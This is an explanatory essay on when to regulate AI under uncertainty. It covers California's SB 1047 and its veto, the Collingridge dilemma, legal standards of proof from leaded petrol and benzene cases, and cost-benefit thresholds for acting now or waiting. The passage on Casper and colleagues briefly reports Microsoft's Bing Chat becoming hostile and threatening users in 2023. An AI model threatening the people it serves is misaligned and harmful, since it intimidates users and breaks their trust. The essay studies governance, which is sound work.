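# Establishing a credible trend before governing an uncertain technology

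## The problem of deciding when to regulate a changing technology

Technology regulation is the use of law to limit the harm that new products and methods do, and much of the difficulty is deciding when to act. A government that acts early has to guess at harms nobody has seen yet, but if it waits, it has to change products, firms and habits that have grown up around the technology. Lawmakers faced this problem with motor cars and nuclear power, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). One possible approach is to check whether repeated measurements already give strong enough evidence of where a technology is heading to support a rule.

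### A vote on harms that had not happened

In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. The bill targeted "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), reproduced the argument of the senator who wrote the bill. He granted that current models did not have these capabilities, but said that safety tests by developers and outside auditors had found "warning signs" that substantially larger models might.

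The members also read a warning from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that rules which wait for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce disagreed with the bill's whole approach, objecting that the size threshold would be obsolete within a year and that size is a poor guide to danger because a small model can pose greater risks than a large one.

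The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The bill's supporters were still saying, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that no existing model had the capabilities in question but that models of the next couple of years might. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He announced with the veto that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to develop such an analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

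The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It counts prediction, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence for policy, along with harms that people have already observed. By that standard, a trajectory can count as evidence, but neither the report nor Newsom's message gives a test for how good the trajectory has to be.

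Four technical terms come up throughout this dispute:

- A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, so membership of the group keeps changing.
- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The bill applied above 10^26 FLOP, about ten times what the largest models of early 2024 had used. A computing cluster of the minimum size that the bill regulated, 10^20 operations per second, would need a million seconds to get there, or about twelve days at full theoretical speed.
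- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The April version of the bill also covered models that matched the benchmark performance of a 10^26 model.
- An **agent** is an AI system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools and taking actions such as creating files or browsing the web.

The senator explained to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, while performance on any single task is harder to predict. This is a problem for the bill, because the capabilities it named, such as helping to build a weapon, are fairly specific sets of tasks and so are harder to predict than general ability.

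### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, somebody must know about the harm or foresee it, and there must still be a way to prevent it by altering the technology. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can still steer the technology but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

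His example was the motor car in 1908. Changing its design or use would have been easy then, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution from mass motoring, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. The parliamentary record for that year supports his point, even though some members of the House of Commons already wanted to regulate cars. In July 1908, Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces (Hansard, 1908). The minister accepted that speed contributed to both. These harms were real, but they were a poor guide to the car's eventual effects. Early in a technology's development, people can see some harms clearly and have no means of telling that others will matter more.

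The control half of the dilemma depends on what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. Entrenchment is also political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it as it spreads and resist control just when the case for control becomes clear.

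Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they doubt that all of them still hold. They also point out that Collingridge did not define "early" and "late" very precisely. Regulation has also worked better in practice than the dilemma implies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, many of the successes in environmental and safety regulation came in cases where a new technology did harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine may still burn fuel, and chemists already know what combustion gives off. The hardest cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

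General-purpose AI seems to belong partly to each group. Its capabilities are about as diffuse as any technology's, but some of the feared harms, such as break-ins to computer networks, use methods that security specialists have studied for decades. If that is right, the knowledge half of the dilemma should be less of a problem for a rule about cyberattacks than for one about "AI risk" in general.

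In response to his dilemma, Collingridge gave up on predicting consequences and recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with remedies such as this one and his advice to keep several technical options open.

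Croy has a good objection to the remedy. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer or government has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. Somebody in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have budgeted for monitoring it. So a policy of staying flexible still needs some prediction. Croy denies that the only choices are ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He thinks most technologies allow reliable predictions to some degree, and that finding out what degree is an empirical job. If evidence from trends is useful at all, it is useful where prediction is partly reliable.

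### The evidence dilemma

With AI, waiting is less certain to resolve regulators' ignorance than Collingridge's argument implies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about new risks and what reduces them emerges slowly. If policymakers act on limited evidence, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful policies, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

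This dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but it emphasizes that the technology changes faster than the law. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Legal scholars call this lag the pacing problem, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as a further difficulty that compounds Collingridge's. Evidence also lags behind the technology. A careful study of one generation of models may appear when people are already using the next, so a regulator who waits for it ends up well informed about systems that hardly matter any more.

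Bengio and colleagues give other reasons why good evidence is scarce, and waiting alone would not remove them. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, a problem they call the evaluation gap. Developers have information about training data and internal test results that outsiders never see. The measures that rules rely on can also go out of date. Rules such as SB 1047 used training compute to identify the models that need attention, but developers have since learned to improve results by using more compute when a model is answering, which a training compute threshold does not count.

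Bengio and colleagues' point about entrenchment also applies to regulation, since bad rules can be as hard to remove as bad technologies. This is a reason not to regulate on any hint of danger, and they do not propose doing so. But demanding more evidence is not neutral either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for more evidence to delay action. They conclude that the first job of AI regulation is to get the evidence produced. That seems right, although a government still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

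If evidence about current systems becomes outdated, evidence about the direction and speed of change may stay useful for longer. This is presumably why Newsom asked for a trajectory.

### Incidents, trends, forecasts and scenarios

Arguments about trajectories often go wrong because people treat quite different kinds of statement as if they supported a rule in the same way.

An incident is a single event. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public's exposure to radiation was so low that the projected number of deaths is zero. The accident proved that such a failure could happen, but one accident could not show how often to expect another or whether reactors were becoming more or less safe. An incident need not involve injury. The final text of the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted the theft of a model's weights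 (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) as a safety incident if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a grave harm.

A trend is a sustained direction of change in something that people measure repeatedly. The cost of developing a leading AI model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anyone with the data can check this claim about the past.

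Bengio and colleagues also forecast that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep rising at the same rate. This forecast is an extrapolation, meaning that it extends a trend beyond the period of measurement. The same record can support different forecasts, depending on the growth rate assumed. For example, if a run costs $300 million today, 3.5-fold annual growth would take the cost past $1 billion in a little under a year. If the cost only doubled each year, it would take about 21 months.

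A scenario describes one way things could go and need not include any claim about how likely that is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared four for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating improvement. Governments can use them to check whether a plan would work in different futures, but they cannot show that the alarming one is coming. The scenarios cover a range because experts do not know which future to expect.

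These distinctions help assess the case that the California senators read in 2024. There was no incident of the kind the bill aimed to prevent. There was a trend relating training compute to average performance. The "warning signs" were test results, which would form a trend only if someone had repeated the same tests on successive models. The claim that the next generation might be dangerous was a forecast with no probability attached. None of this makes the bill a mistake, but the trend in average performance, which was the best-supported part of the case, was also the least directly connected to the harm.

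### What a targeted intervention is

When evidence is weak or partial, regulators can choose a targeted intervention instead of sweeping regulation or none. A targeted intervention is a rule limited to a named risk, a defined set of actors or products, and a stated remedy. Bommasani and colleagues use "targeted interventions" to mean measures that balance a technology's benefits against its material risks. The definition here is narrower because a rule can strike that balance and still be very broad.

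By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a general ban in a 2023 open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Such a pause applies to a system regardless of its purpose or the danger it poses. Even without new regulation, California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. But this liability mostly compensates people after they have been hurt, which is of limited use against mass casualties.

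SB 1047 fell between the two. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, along with some costly adaptations of them. It listed the harms that counted and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down promptly, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

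The bill was narrow by most standards, but Newsom still thought it focused on the wrong thing. He wrote that it applied strict standards to large models doing even the most basic jobs, while smaller specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. His complaint shows that a narrow rule can still cover the wrong models. Whether it covers the right ones depends on how well the feature it uses, here the scale of training, predicts harm, and judging that again requires evidence.

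A legislator who wants to act on a trend therefore has three questions to settle. The first is how much proof a government should require before it restricts a technology. Legal systems differ on this, and some allow precaution where the science is uncertain. The second is what kind of trend meets that requirement without assuming abilities that no existing system has shown. The third is which risk a rule based on such a trend should name, whom it should bind, and what would lead the government to tighten or repeal it.

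## How much proof regulators have required

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an authority may or must act. Regulators have never agreed on a single standard. The European Union (EU) keeps a new pesticide off the market until its maker shows it is safe, while most other products stay on sale until somebody shows they are dangerous. The standards in use fall roughly into four levels, from least to most demanding.

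| Standard | What somebody has to show | Who has to show it | Where it has applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be ruled out | That the product is safe; otherwise the restriction stands | The producer | EU approval of medicines, pesticides and food additives |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | That a first scientific evaluation points to a dangerous effect, even if nobody can yet size the risk | Usually the authority, which may then pass the burden to the producer | European Commission guidelines of 2000 |
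| Significant risk | That the risk is large enough to matter, given how likely and how severe the harm is | The authority | US rules on leaded petrol and workplace chemicals |
| Demonstrated harm | That the product is already doing damage | The authority | National air-quality standards under the US Clean Air Act of 1970 |

The third column matters as much as the second, because when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, the side with the burden of proof loses.

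### Precaution in international and European law

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are sure of it. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Principle 15 bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is milder than the precautionary principle's reputation suggests, because it rules out only one reason for delay. It doesn't set a minimum level of evidence or specify who must provide it, so a government could comply and still require a good deal of proof.

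Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), scientists must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it as completely as they can. Regulators may then take precautions if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Public anxiety alone does not meet this test. The Commission treats how much risk to accept as a political decision, and it accepts that the right response may be to start a research project or to do nothing.

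An authority that acts must meet six conditions. It must keep the measure proportionate to its chosen level of protection, treat comparable cases alike, and stay consistent with its measures in similar fields. It must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. It must review the measure as the science develops, and it must be able to say who will produce the missing evidence. The last two conditions seem the most useful for a fast-changing technology, because they make a precautionary rule temporary without giving it an expiry date. Similarly, World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health let a country restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but the country must then look for better evidence and reconsider the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission interprets "provisional" as depending on the state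 of scientific knowledge rather than on a fixed time limit.

In most cases, European consumers and the associations that represent them must prove that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. An authority acting on precaution may require a particular producer to prove that its product is not dangerous, but the European Commission's guidelines do not make this a general rule.

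### Leaded petrol and benzene

American courts have had to decide what "danger" and "risk" mean when the evidence is incomplete. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

The agency had a difficult case to prove. High doses of lead are poisonous, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but people also took in lead from food and old paint. Nobody could find an unexposed population to serve as a control group. Cars had been emitting lead at current rates for no more than 15 to 20 years, too short a time to reveal the effects of a lifetime's exposure, and researchers could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get results sooner.

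The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm from the lead in petrol, considered on its own. One of them, Ethyl, added that the harm must at least be probable. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), five of the nine judges rejected these arguments. They pointed out that a town can be in danger from a hurricane that misses it, so danger does not require injury. It does not require a fixed probability either, because it also depends on severity. The majority held that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means that the minimum probability is *k/h*, where *h* is the severity of the harm and *k* is a constant. If one harm is a hundred times worse than another, regulating it requires only a hundredth of the probability. The judges did not set a value for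 *k*, so agencies and courts still have to argue about it case by case.

The majority also listed the kinds of evidence that the EPA could rely on, including conclusions drawn "from trends among facts" and theoretical projections from imperfect data, provided that the agency reasoned rationally and did not act on hunches. This is unusually direct legal support for using a trend as evidence. However, everybody agreed that the substance in this case was toxic at some dose, so the EPA did not need a trend to show that the hazard existed.

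Another part of the same Act set a higher standard, requiring the EPA to find that a pollutant was having an adverse effect before listing it for national air-quality standards. Listing obliged every state to control the pollutant on a mandatory timetable, with health taking precedence over cost, and the majority thought it reasonable for Congress to want firmer proof before so much disruption. The lead rule, by comparison, gradually reduced one ingredient of one product. In another case, over asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior, a federal court had accepted a "reasonable medical concern" based on an unproved theory that swallowing the fibres causes cancer, but it gave the mining company a reasonable time to stop dumping. In both cases, weaker evidence was enough for a gentler remedy. Probably the best legal argument for targeted interventions is that they need less proof because they cause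 less disruption if they turn out to be mistaken.

The US Supreme Court was less accommodating in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but there was little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to presume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. This was in effect a "cannot be ruled out" standard, with the burden of proof on employers.

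The Court struck the limit down. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk. He reasoned that because employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA's presumption would have let it impose enormous costs on all those employers for little benefit.

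The 50% threshold applies to the claim that the risk is significant, and the harm itself can be far less likely than that. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. He did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and he let the agency err towards overprotection as long as reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions.

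Under this standard, OSHA may have given up a case it could have won. An industry witness had estimated that current exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate there would be 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or one for every 2,000 workers, which is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. OSHA could have argued that even the industry's figure was significant, but it declined to rely on that figure and said the benefits were impossible to quantify precisely.

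Only three of the nine justices signed the passage on the burden of proof, although five voted against the limit. Critics think the requirement fails where evidence is thinnest. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warned that if courts insisted on numbers in climate cases, agencies would have to choose between doing nothing and "pretending more certainty than they really feel". The worry is fair, but Stevens partly addressed it by saying that an agency unsure where to set a limit can require monitoring and medical tests at levels below the limit, and use the results to check its assumptions. OSHA's rule set such a level at half the exposure limit, and nobody challenged it.

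### Sunstein's objection to precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to the strongest form of precaution, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids every option. For example, keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated.

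Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anybody holds the version that critics attack. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* itself separates the strong version from a weak one, which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. Principle 15 is a weak version. The European guidelines address Sunstein's point more directly by requiring regulators to compare action with inaction. Similarly, a 1970 American law required the EPA to find that the likely replacement for a petrol additive would be less dangerous before it could prohibit the additive.

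Some sympathisers with the precautionary principle think the debate is still open. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the principle but finds that earlier work had not adequately answered some fundamental challenges to it. *There is no core to precaution* abandons the idea of a single rule and describes precaution as a set of practices like those navigators use.

The weak version of the precautionary principle seems to survive the objection that it leads to paralysis, but it then adds little. The regulator's decision depends mostly on weighing the harms on both sides, and the principle adds only that uncertainty is no excuse for skipping that step. Product approval avoids paralysis more crudely, because legislators have already decided to worry more about bad medicines than about late ones.

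### The case for a high bar in AI

In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom against SB 1047. The passages that Casper and colleagues quote from the letter amount to an argument with three premises, the first of them implicit:

1. A government should impose costly duties on developers only if scientific evidence shows that their products do, or probably will do, the harm in question.
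2. There is "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help to create weapons.
3. The bill could have harmful side effects, including on American competitiveness.

The writers concluded that California should not adopt the bill yet. They conceded that the risks might justify precaution, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Others have supported the first premise. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems, before departing from existing rules. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful enough to guide policy, because there is no past data to calibrate them.

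The second premise was broadly true in 2024 if "evidence" means harm that has already happened. Transformer, an online publication that favoured regulation, agreed but replied that nobody should want such evidence, because the only way to get it is through a catastrophe. The letter's argument therefore depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, the first premise rules out prevention altogether, which few people would accept for nuclear reactors. If test results and trends also count, the first premise is much more reasonable, but the second needs a new defence, since the bill's author had already cited warning signs from safety tests. The first premise also requires harm to be probable, however severe it would be, which is the standard Ethyl argued for unsuccessfully.

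### Casper and colleagues' reply

Casper and colleagues first reply to the second premise, arguing that the evidence on AI is thin partly because of who collects it. In early 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, and the companies facing regulation employ or fund many of them.

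A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because even with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight, nine in a row would go well about one time in twenty.

In their second reply, which addresses the first premise, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because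 those rules produce the missing understanding.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, all about process rather than particular risks. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their frontier models, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, document their security and computing resources, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's paperwork with that of its competitors. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States had adopted one. Transparency laws have since covered more of the list.

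This is a good but partial answer to the letter. Most of the duties in SB 1047 were procedural by this definition, so the members of Congress were asking for the kind of proof that suits a ban. But the distinction is not always clear, since a developer that must follow its own safety protocol may have to hold back a product. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. That is plausible for registration but less so for yearly outside assessments, where they argue that the big developers have already promised to do something similar.

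### Does the tobacco comparison hold?

Casper and colleagues also compare the current demand for more evidence with earlier ones. They print three unlabelled quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the 2024 letter. The third is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain for drastic action. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in the company's campaign of delay and called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

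The two cases differ despite the similar wording. In 1965 smokers were already dying in numbers that epidemiologists could count and compare with deaths among non-smokers, and the industry was disputing the cause. In 2024 the members of Congress were pointing out, correctly, that a harm had not occurred. People with no stake in the outcome might use the same words whenever evidence really is weak, so the wording is not evidence of whether a case is strong or weak.

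The problem of incentives does carry over from tobacco. Casper and colleagues note that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose; a later version added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such incentives are a reason to check these arguments more carefully and to obtain the companies' own data, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

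Climate change and ozone depletion are closer precedents for an unobserved harm, because researchers used a physical mechanism and measurements to predict the damage before anyone had detected it. For AI, the comparison is only as good as the explanation of how a measured capability would lead to an injury.

### A middle position

The call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others. It is more moderate than the congressional letter. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", much as Congress required the firmest proof for the most disruptive powers in the Clean Air Act. They also want a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses in advance. Casper and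 colleagues found the article's milestones "unworkably vague" and said it was hard to tell what would count as reaching them.

The group had grown to 20 members by 2025, and its arguments had become more specific. It noted that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. Medicine has formal systems for grading evidence, which AI mostly lacks. The group distinguished risks that already cause harm, such as scams and faked intimate images, from those with partial evidence, such as AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. It also wanted governments to produce more evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

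They are close to Casper and colleagues on all of this. The two groups disagree mostly about emphasis and about whom to suspect of stalling. Neither has said how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, the question SB 1047's supporters and opponents most needed answered.

### When developers cannot rule a danger out

While legislators argued about high standards of proof, some AI companies adopted a very low one for themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer had to show that a model would not give such help or else add protection, even without proof that it would.

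OSHA lost in the Supreme Court with a standard much like this, and the objection to it was sound. No test can prove that something is perfectly safe, so an authority that can act whenever harm "cannot be ruled out" can restrict whatever it likes. The companies' version is easier to defend. The harm is extreme, so a small probability is enough under the reasoning in the leaded petrol case, and the remedy was mild, since the models still went on sale.

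The standard also needs a test that a harmless model would pass. If a model's advice on pathogens is plainly worse than what a novice could find with a search engine, the developer can rule out meaningful help. If successive models improve until the developer can no longer say this, its failure to rule out the danger is some evidence of danger. Without such a record, the developer may be unable to rule out the danger only because nobody designed a good test. The standard was also voluntary, and a company that sets its own burden of proof can lower that burden when a competitor is about to overtake it. *Transformer* made a similar point about voluntary commitments in general, citing reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI.

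### Who brings the evidence

When a regulator bears the burden of proof, much depends on what evidence reaches it. An American agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comment, and consider the comments before finalising the rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence commenters submitted on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its performance against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter statistically, allowing for comment length and for differences between organisations and between proposals.

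Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which an industry gains control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match, but found little sign of it in the comments. They also remark that firms calling for evidence-based policy supply little evidence themselves.

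Much of the cited research was very new. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42% of citations to research articles, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another. Self-citation was also common, but 38 companies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations accounted for 55% of it. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the papers were preprints, compared with 38% for universities, though Tran and colleagues present this difference only as a lead for further study.

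A count of citations is a rough measure of evidence. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model would score lower than a university that cites 30 papers, even though the company may tell an agency more. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, and they could not tell whether the citations influenced regulators, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Their results suggest that an agency that must prove a significant risk from AI cannot rely on the industry's comments for that proof. Much of what it receives from other commenters will be research that has not yet been peer reviewed.

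## Weighing a rule that comes too early against one that comes too late

Courts and agencies seldom quantify how probable a harm must be to justify a rule. Anyone willing to estimate the costs can find this threshold with a short calculation, which can also show what a regulator gains or loses by waiting.

### The action threshold

Suppose a government must either adopt a rule now or never adopt it. Let *C* be the cost of the rule, *L* the loss if the harm arrives, *e* the share of that loss the rule prevents and *p* the probability of the harm. The government pays *C* for certain and can expect to save *p* × *e* × *L*. Acting is therefore better than never acting when

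*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If the rule costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%.

The threshold is low because a missed warning costs far more than a false alarm. A false alarm, or a rule against a harm that would not have occurred, wastes $2 billion. If officials judge the evidence too weak and the harm then occurs, it costs $48 billion more than if they had acted in time. At the 4% threshold, a government that adopts 25 such rules can expect 24 false alarms and one success, so it breaks even.

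The judges in the leaded petrol case did not specify the constant that links probability to severity. Here it is *C*/*e*, so it depends on how much of the loss the rule prevents as well as on what the rule costs. If a rule costs the same $2 billion but prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%. If it prevents a fiftieth, the threshold is 100%, and the rule is not worth adopting even against a certain harm. Proving that a danger is real therefore does not justify a particular rule by itself. When Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered the wrong models, he was in effect saying that *e* was low.

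A cheap, narrow rule needs much less evidence to justify it. If it costs $0.5 billion and prevents 40% of the loss, the threshold is 1.25%.

*C* is easy to underestimate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list several costs of premature AI rules in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups, open-source developers may face new barriers, and restrictions may block defensive uses of AI. Researchers may also drop projects, and nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. These costs are diffuse and slow to appear, so people tend to give them less weight than a vivid disaster.

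### The value of waiting

Governments usually have a third choice, to wait and decide later. Economists have studied this choice mostly through decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

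The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Leaving it alone for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, a commitment to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. If the government waits to find out, it can preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore justified only if the benefit is above 230, whereas the threshold in a conventional cost-benefit study would be 190.

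Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain payoffs of two choices, the option value is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The left-hand term is the average payoff to somebody who learns the facts and then chooses. The right-hand term is the payoff to somebody who must choose now on averages alone. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

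He also explains that waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

The same reasoning applies to the $2 billion rule. Suppose the probability of harm is 10%. If the government never acts, its expected loss is $10 billion. If it acts now, it pays $2 billion and still expects to lose $5 billion, for a total of $7 billion. If it waits for conclusive evidence and adopts the rule only when the harm is coming, its expected loss is 10% of $52 billion, or $5.2 billion. Waiting saves $1.8 billion compared with acting now, because nine times out of ten the government never has to pay for the rule.

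However, this assumes that a late rule works as well as an early one. If a late rule prevents only a share *e′* of the loss, acting now is better than waiting when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + (*e* − *e′*)*L*). The threshold is very sensitive to what delay does to the rule:

| Share of the loss that a late rule prevents | Probability above which acting now is best |
|---|---|
| 50% (delay does no damage) | None: waiting is always at least as good |
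| 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% |

These figures are as favourable to waiting as possible, because they are based on the assumption that evidence will settle the question before the harm arrives. If no evidence is coming, the threshold goes back to 4%. This is another reason for the reporting and testing duties that Casper and colleagues favour.

Quasi-option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

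### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

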